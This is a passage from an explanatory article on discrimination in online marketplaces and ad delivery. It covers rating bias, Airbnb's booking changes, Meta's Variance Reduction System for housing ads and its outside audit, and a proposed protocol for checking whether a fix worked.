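Uneven ratings can create real differences in the groups' work. With ten places on the list, a rating bias of 0.3 and only five places guaranteed to well-rated providers, most of the dominant group made the effort. Most of the marginalised group did not, apparently because effort too rarely earned them a good rating. This resembles the self-fulfilling beliefs in Coate and Loury's model. When the platform guaranteed all ten places to well-rated providers, both groups made the effort.

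Relying more heavily on ratings has a drawback, however. Once both groups are making the effort, each extra place for a well-rated provider makes the customer more likely to get good service. Beyond a certain number, extra places also reduce the work marginalised providers get, because the bias keeps some of them off the list. A platform that ignores which group providers belong to has to choose between improving service and protecting marginalised providers' work.

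Reserving places largely removes this conflict. Suppose the list has 20 places, all for well-rated providers, and everyone makes the effort. With a rating bias of 0.15, 17 of the 20 marginalised providers have a good rating at any time. If the platform draws at random from the 37 well-rated providers, the marginalised group gets an average of 9.2 places. If it first gives three places to that group and then draws the other 17 from the remaining 34 providers, the group gets an average of 3 + 17 × 14/34 = 10, or half. In Smit and Santos's simulations, three was also the best number at this level of bias, and nine was the best when the bias was 0.5. This hardly affected customers, since the platform was replacing one well-rated provider with another.

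The number of reserved places has to be about right, because fairness fell quickly on either side of the best value. Reserving many places when there was little bias also weakened the dominant group's reason to make an effort. Smit and Santos therefore tested a platform that knew only a range for the bias, whose true value was 0.35. Even when the range ran from about 0.09 to 0.61, preparing for the worst case did almost as well on average as aiming for the best average, and both did better than reserving no places. The ranges were centred on the true value, though, so a firm that consistently overestimated its customers' bias could still over-correct.

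The plumbers' marketplace would need a different version of the remedy. In the model, every place on the list has the same value, but real customers mostly look at the top. All six plumbers in the earlier example are already on the page, so guaranteeing group B three places would change nothing. Alternating the groups, starting with group A, would still leave group B with 25 per cent less attention than group A, compared with 45 per cent less in the original order. The firm would also have to vary which group came first to make attention equal.

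The model also assumes that customers cannot tell who belongs to which group until after they book. If customers can tell and prefer group A, they will pass over the plumbers in the reserved places. Smit and Santos acknowledge that hiding group membership completely is an idealisation. In one eBay experiment they cite, baseball cards sold for 20 per cent less when the photograph showed them held in a Black hand.

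#### Whether the firm may use group membership

Smit and Santos do not settle whether reserving places in this way is lawful. Unlike a rule on ties, reserving places selects people by group. The American law against race discrimination in contracts applies whichever race a rule favours, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women probably broke it. EU law lets member states adopt "positive action" to make up for disadvantage, but in 1995 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for some public posts. Reserving places for group B would be legally risky in both the US and the EU, especially if a rule that ignored group would do nearly as well.

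Adjusting the ratings raises the same problem. Smit and Santos describe a proposal by Goel, Rutagarama and Faltings to make the smallest changes to average ratings that leave them almost uncorrelated with group. The firm would still have to decide how much of the correlation was bias, and it would need to know everyone's group.

### Hidden photographs and automatic acceptance

Changes to ratings and rankings leave users free to refuse people. Airbnb has tried to limit that freedom for hosts, who accept or reject guests, by hiding who is asking and by taking the decision away from them.

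Since 2018, Airbnb hosts have not seen a guest's photograph until they accept the booking. Airbnb reported in 2022 that this had narrowed the gap in booking success between guests perceived as Black and those perceived as white by less than half a percentage point, or about a fifth. It had no significant effect for other groups. The small effect is not surprising, because hosts could still see first names and most reservations already went through Instant Book, which confirms a booking without asking the host. Entrepreneur reports that Airbnb was also testing a rule in Oregon that showed only a guest's initials until the host confirmed the booking.

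A host who cannot see a guest's photograph may still learn the guest's race through conversation. In a lawsuit described in Atlanta Black Star's *Airbnb host in peaceful white neighborhood in Atlanta rejected guest* (2026), a Black woman alleges that the managers of a house near Atlanta seemed ready to approve her long-term stay until they learned her race. She told WSB-TV that nobody replied after she sent them information about herself, and her request expired. A court has yet to test her account, but any host who can ask questions before accepting a guest could learn the guest's race in the way she alleges.

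Hiding photographs also has a drawback. Airbnb acknowledged in *Guest profile photos* that many hosts want to know what a guest looks like before opening the door, and that some feel safer for it. Hosts can still require guests to have a photograph, but they don't see it until they accept the booking. The rule protects only guests, since Airbnb always shows hosts' photographs. A marketplace that adapted it to protect the plumbers would have to hide photographs of the people offering the service, whom customers are about to let into their homes.

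Automatic acceptance should work whatever the host's motive, because a host who makes no decision cannot act on dislike or a mistaken belief. But some hosts allowed Instant Book only for guests whom every previous host had recommended, and guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews than others. In November 2022 Airbnb relaxed what counts as a good record, and estimated that at least 5 million more people could use Instant Book as a result. It also let the booker's travel companions receive their own reviews, and made pending requests more prominent, so hosts left fewer unanswered.

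Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares the share of attempted bookings in the United States that succeeded before and after these changes.

| | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guests perceived as white | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Guests perceived as Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap | 2.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Extra failures for guests perceived as Black | 46% | 37% |

The last row, calculated from the others, is less impressive than the fall in the gap. In 2021, bookings by guests perceived as Black failed 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent for guests perceived as white. In 2023 the figures were 5.2 and 3.8 per cent. If failures had fallen in the same proportion for both groups, the gap would have narrowed by about 1 percentage point, out of the actual 1.3. Most of the narrowing therefore came from bookings failing less often for everyone, which is a real benefit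 to guests perceived as Black but only weak evidence of less discrimination.

The figures also do not show which change was responsible. Airbnb made 535 updates to its service over three years. Because it had no control group, the mix of guests, the supply of homes or the state of the travel market could also have contributed. The company's own figures for the photographs, which isolate one change, are more useful for choosing a remedy.

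Platforms can also limit users' discretion selectively. Lambin and Palikot cite research on ride-hailing in which software that rematches riders reduces the effect of drivers' prejudice. Smit and Santos describe a proposal by Monachou and Ashlagi that a platform stop matching minority workers with employers who have a pattern of discriminatory rejections until reviews have shown how skilled the workers are. This would spare new workers some rejections, but it would also deny them any jobs those employers would have offered.

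### Choosing for the plumbers' marketplace

Suppose the firm's tests show that customers book the two groups equally often from the same place on the list, and return visits show equally good work. The fault then lies in the ratings and the rule that sorts by them. The firm should change the rule first and then the rating form, because it can change the rule in days.

Rounding averages to one decimal place would create ties, but individual plumbers' averages vary by chance around their group's average. After 300 jobs, about 13 per cent of group B's plumbers would have enough four-star ratings to fall to 4.8, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of group A's. It would be safer to treat everyone above 4.7 as equal and list them in a new random order for each search, because almost no competent plumber from either group would fall below 4.7 by chance. This rule would also avoid the legal risk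 of reserved places.

The new form could ask whether the repair fixed the fault and whether the customer would hire the plumber again. The firm would also have to convert the old ratings. If it only added 100 fair ratings to each plumber's existing 300, three quarters of the old gap would remain. Counting both fours and fives as positive would remove the gap at once. Customers could then no longer tell a very good plumber from a good one, but the firm could partly make up for this by showing each plumber's rate of return visits. It should check whether customers who doubt group B are quicker to call its plumbers back, which would bias that measure.

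Suppose instead that the ratings are fair, but 10 per cent of enquiries to new group A plumbers lead to bookings, compared with only 7 per cent for new group B plumbers. Established plumbers from the two groups do equally well. This pattern suggests that customers doubt group B's newcomers, and thumbs would be the wrong choice because they would prolong that doubt. A random order would not be enough either. The two groups would get the same number of enquiries, but after 20 enquiries each, 23 per cent of group B's newcomers would still be waiting for a first job, compared with 12 per cent of group A's.

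The firm should keep its detailed ratings but assign newcomers' first few bookings itself, rather than letting customers choose. It could give every newcomer, from either group, five small jobs, such as fixing dripping taps, and promise to put right any bad work free of charge. If one job in twenty went wrong and cost £80 to redo, the promise would cost about £20 per newcomer. Established plumbers would lose those jobs, and some customers would object to having no choice. Five is a guess, since one good review was enough to remove the detectable gap in the Airbnb experiment with invented guests, but it took about twenty on BlaBlaCar.

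The plan depends on customers being doubtful about group B's newcomers rather than hostile to them. Hostile customers may cancel when they see which plumber is coming, and those who don't cancel may rate the work lower than it deserves. If group B's newcomers earned good reviews from their assigned jobs and customers still passed them over, more information would not help, and the firm would have to keep assigning work or hide names and photographs until the customer had booked.

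## Checking that the change worked

A change can close a measured gap without helping the people who were losing out. Meta, for example, built the Variance Reduction System to stop its housing ads from skewing by sex and race. Meta met every official target, but an outside test found that ads under the system reached fewer people.

In 2022 the US government accused Meta of breaking the Fair Housing Act in how it targeted and delivered housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid a $115,054 penalty and promised a system that would make the people who saw each housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser had chosen.

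### How the system measures and corrects a skew

The measurement starts with an ad's *eligible audience*, everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of all the ads these people saw in that time. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of this ad's *impressions*, the times the ad appeared on a screen, including repeat views by the same person.

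variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 0.5, and their delivery ratios are 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. One impression in ten would have to move from women to men to make the two distributions match. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else.)

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surname and postcode, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

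The system corrects a skew by changing the ad's bids, as *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains. Whenever a housing ad competes for a place on someone's screen, a machine-learning controller predicts whether showing it to that person would reduce the variance. The controller works from a summary of the person's activity on the platform and the direction of the ad's current skew, and does not receive the person's sex or race. Its decision sets a multiplier for the advertiser's bid, which raises or lowers the total value Meta uses to rank competing ads.

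In the earlier auction example, the employer's $10 bid gave its ad a total value of 0.25 for men and 0.15 for women, against a rival's 0.20. Multiplying the bid by 1.6 for women raises the ad's value for them to 0.21, so both men and women see it. Multiplying the bid by 0.7 for men instead lowers the ad's value for them to 0.19, so neither group sees it. Either change removes the difference in whether men and women see the ad.

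Timmaraju and colleagues, who worked at Meta, tested two ways of adjusting bids in a two-week live test. Raising bids alone cut the share of ads with a gender variance above 10 per cent by 54 per cent, and the share with a race variance above 10 per cent by 30 per cent. Also lowering every bid that was not raised increased those cuts to 76 and 54 per cent. But this measure counts only how many ads are out of balance, so it would improve even if lower bids meant that fewer people saw the ads.

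Meta and the Justice Department also had to agree on how many ads should pass. They could not reasonably require every ad to pass, because chance makes some audiences uneven. If an ad gets 300 impressions at random from an evenly divided audience, its variance will exceed 5 per cent about one time in twelve. The targets that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) reported to the court rose in three stages, reaching their final level in December 2023. The table shows the final targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, and the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). Guidehouse, a consultancy, was the independent reviewer. Meta proposed and paid it, with the department's consent.

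| Ads that must pass | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

### What the outside test found

Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, one copy with the system and one without. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, which switches the system on, so the researchers could not run a real housing ad without it. Instead, they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, and declared one copy of each as a housing ad. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

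The system reduced variance, as the settlement required. Race variance was above 10 per cent without the system in all 18 pairs that measured race. The system brought it below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Gender variance needed little correction, since it was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures depend on an estimate of Meta's eligible ratios, which Imana and colleagues could not see. They used the average audience of the ads that the system had corrected, so those ads were bound to look fairly balanced against that average. But a separate check supports the estimate. Meta matched the researchers' lists of names to real accounts at different rates for different groups, and about 43 per cent of the matched people were Black, close to the estimated eligible ratio of 42 per cent.

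With the system on, an ad's *reach*, the number of different people who saw it, was also 9.8 per cent lower on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people was 12.0 per cent higher. The second figure mostly follows from the first, because spreading a fixed budget over 9.8 per cent fewer people raises the cost of each by about 11 per cent. The researchers gave the two copies separate audiences so that they would not bid against each other. Other advertisers may therefore have competed harder for one audience than the other, but most pairs showed the same pattern.

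The improvement also did not extend fully to other kinds of ad. Meta promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Without the system, 60 to 65 per cent of its impressions went to Black users. The share fell to 43 to 44 per cent when the ad was labelled as housing, but was still 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as a job or credit ad. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that Meta corrected less where no court was checking.

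### Passing the test without helping anyone

Part of the problem is that the official measure counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a gender variance of zero. Repetition has some value, since people often ignore an ad the first time, but women who never see the ad cannot respond to it.

Another weakness is that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much as one with a million. Because 81 per cent of ads must have a race variance of 10 per cent or less, Meta may leave the other 19 per cent uncorrected, and it may choose which. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using nearly 33,000 political ads, whose sizes Meta publishes. Exempting a random 19 per cent of them would leave out 19 per cent of impressions, but exempting the largest 19 per cent would leave out 79 per cent. They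 do not show that Meta exempted its large advertisers, though Guidehouse could have checked, since it received figures for each ad. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns.

The baseline can also contain an older skew. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn, argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier ad delivery. Suppose women are half of the people who fit an advertiser's criteria, but Meta has shown them only 40 per cent of all ads in the past month. Their eligible ratio is 0.4, so a housing ad that gives women 40 per cent of its impressions has no variance.

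The most serious weakness is that *levelling down*, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, counts as success. Suppose a housing ad could reach 1,000 people in each of two groups, and reaches 10 per cent of group A and 6 per cent of group B. Nobody sees it twice, and the eligible ratios are equal.

| | Group A | Group B | Variance | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | 6% | 12.5% | 160 |
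| Levelled down | 6% | 6% | 0 | 120 |
| Shared out | 8% | 8% | 0 | 160 |
| Levelled up | 10% | 10% | 0 | 200 |

All three changes close the gap and get a perfect score. In the levelled-down version, 40 people in group A lose the chance to see the ad, and nobody in group B gains one. If the ad is for a single flat, the 60 people in group B who saw it benefit from having fewer rivals, but the other 940 gain nothing. Even that benefit disappears if the advertiser has room for everyone who applies.

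Imana and colleagues tested six pairs of hair-product ads for levelling down. In four pairs, both groups they compared saw less of the ad once the system was on. Advertisers would not normally declare such an ad as housing, and its skew towards Black women is harmless, so the test shows that the system can level down but not how often it does so with real housing ads.

### Splitting the budget instead

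The higher cost was avoidable. Imana and colleagues ran another 36 comparisons between Meta's system and a much simpler method, which split each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns aimed separately at Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, the simpler method reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person.

Equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences. If 1,000 men cost $10 to reach and 1,000 women cost $12, spending $10 on each sex reaches 1,000 men and 833 women. That gap is modest. If each person sees the ad once and the eligible audience is half men and half women, the variance is 4.5 per cent. An advertiser could close the gap by moving about 90 cents from the men's budget to the women's.

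Housing advertisers could not do this themselves because Meta, to prevent discrimination, does not let them target by sex. Meta would have to split the budget for them, which seems feasible because it already estimates users' race and automatically divides advertisers' budgets between campaigns. The method also treats people differently by group more openly than a bid multiplier does, so it might face the same legal objections as reserving places in search results.

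### After the court's oversight ended

The settlement ran for four years and ended on 27 June 2026. The court could enforce it only during that term, so unless the parties obtained an extension, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or pay for a reviewer. The Justice Department's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations ended the same day. The department's page on the case lists only five reviews, the last of which Guidehouse updated in December 2024.

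Meta still restricts how advertisers choose audiences for housing, job and financial ads. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, recorded on 9 July that advertisers still had to declare these ads. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, a guide for advertisers updated in May 2026, advertisers running them cannot select one sex, exclude a location or choose an area smaller than a 15-mile radius in the United States. But the skew at issue arises after advertisers have made their choices, when Meta's software decides who in the chosen audience sees the ad.

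The guide does not mention the Variance Reduction System, so it leaves open whether the software still adjusts bids. Outsiders could find out by repeating the paired test. Each pair costs $40 in advertising, so all 36 would cost $1,440.

### A protocol for checking a fix

The weaknesses in Meta's case suggest how the plumbers' marketplace should check its own change. Suppose it has decided to list all plumbers rated above 4.7 in random order.

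1. Choose the outcome that harms people. For group B this is income from the site. Ratings would be a poor choice, because a new rating form can shrink the rating gap whatever happens to earnings.
2. Set up a comparison group before the change. Airbnb had none, so its figures could not show which of its changes had worked. Giving the new list to half of the customers in each town would not be clean either, because both halves book the same plumbers. A group B plumber whom the new list keeps busy has no time for customers using the old one. The firm should instead pick ten towns at random for the new rule and keep the old rule in ten others.
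3. Measure every group's level as well as the gap. In the six-plumber example, group A earns £12,800 a month through the site and group B £7,200. If both earn £10,000 under the new rule, group B has gained £2,800. If customers dislike the random order and so many leave that both groups earn £7,200, the gap has closed just as completely and group B has gained nothing.
4. Record who pays. Group A has to lose some work, because only one plumber can be at the top of a list. The firm should also record lost commission, customers' waiting times and return visits for bad repairs.
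5. Decide in advance what counts as success. With few plumbers, a test may find "no significant difference" even though a large gap remains. The firm could require the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in earnings to lie within, say, 5 per cent of the average.
6. Repeat the check after people have adapted, and include everyone who was on the site at the start, even those who left.

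How often to repeat the check depends on how quickly people respond. Timmaraju and colleagues found that results usually took two weeks to settle, as long as their live test lasted. Neither that test nor the one-day ads of Imana and colleagues could show whether advertisers would later spend more to make up for the higher cost, or stop advertising. On the marketplace, group A's plumbers might cut their prices after losing work, and customers might start choosing by photograph once the order of the list no longer helps them. The firm could check after one month, six months and a year. It should also look for the gap in places the change did not touch, such as tips, cancellations or emergency call-outs.

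### People whose group is unknown

All these measurements require knowing who belongs to which group. Errors in estimated race make a gap look smaller, so they can make a fix look better than it is. If the estimate puts a fifth of each group's members in the other group, and the groups have equal eligible ratios, a true variance of 15 per cent appears as 9 per cent, and an ad that exceeds a 10 per cent limit appears to meet it. Real errors are less regular, but Guidehouse confirmed with synthetic data that the results change with the probability required to assign someone a race. Guidehouse considered Meta's 50 per cent cut-off reasonable because it is the usual one.

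Meta also adds random noise to the counts for each group, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Imana and colleagues object that anyone could make the same estimate from a surname and a postcode. The noise also makes an audit harder to interpret, because Meta could attribute any discrepancy to it.

Some people drop out of the measurement. Meta's figures leave out impressions for users whose sex is unknown, and its race figures leave out those whose area is unknown or too thinly populated for an estimate. Guidehouse calculated that these omissions were too small to change its verdict. Such omissions matter more on Google, where many people search without logging in. *Into the Unknown* reports work with a US state agency whose ads for small-business owners had, in some settings, gone disproportionately to men. Google lets advertisers target people it labels male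 or female, but not those it cannot label, so splitting the budget between men and women would have excluded everyone without a label. The paper cites evidence that unlabeled people are more likely to be poor, because they leave fewer traces online, or to be non-binary.

The researchers designed a split that kept unlabelled people in the audience, and ran it in January and February 2025. This compromise produced less skew than ignoring gender and cost less than targeting each group separately. They tested it in one campaign on one search engine, which does not show how large the saving would be elsewhere.

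The marketplace can ask its plumbers which group they belong to, but some will not answer. Suppose 400 say group A, 400 say group B, and 200 decline. Those who answered average ten bookings a month in both groups, while those who declined average six. The firm would be wrong to announce that the gap had closed, because if everyone who declined belongs to group B, that group's true average is 8.7, 13 per cent below group A's. The firm should separately report the bookings of those who declined and investigate why they are low.

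### Who should do the audit

Under the settlement, the reviewer could not be anyone who had already worked on the case for Meta or the government, and a court could choose the reviewer if the two sides disagreed. Guidehouse recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad, and its figures matched Meta's exactly. It also tested the calculation on made-up data. But according to Imana and colleagues, it received no information on costs and placed no test ads. Its job was to check whether Meta had met the agreed targets, which did not cover reach or cost, and a reviewer whom Meta did not pay would have reached the same verdict with the same instructions.

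Outside researchers can choose their own questions, and Imana and colleagues found the rise in costs that the official reviews could not have found. But they had to infer race from location, guess the eligible ratios, and use only ads that were not for housing. They suggest giving auditors protected access to the scores that decide Meta's auctions, and having official reviewers run test ads too.

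On the marketplace, the firm has to run the trial, because only the firm can change the list in ten towns. But it should not choose the measure of success alone. A regulator or the plumbers' trade association could agree with the firm beforehand on the outcome to measure and the margin, and appoint a reviewer who can see each plumber's earnings and make test searches. The firm could pay the reviewer without having any say in the appointment. It should also commit in advance to publishing both groups' earnings, whatever they are. Otherwise its lawyers might be able to keep an embarrassing result private, as Workday's did with its bias tests.
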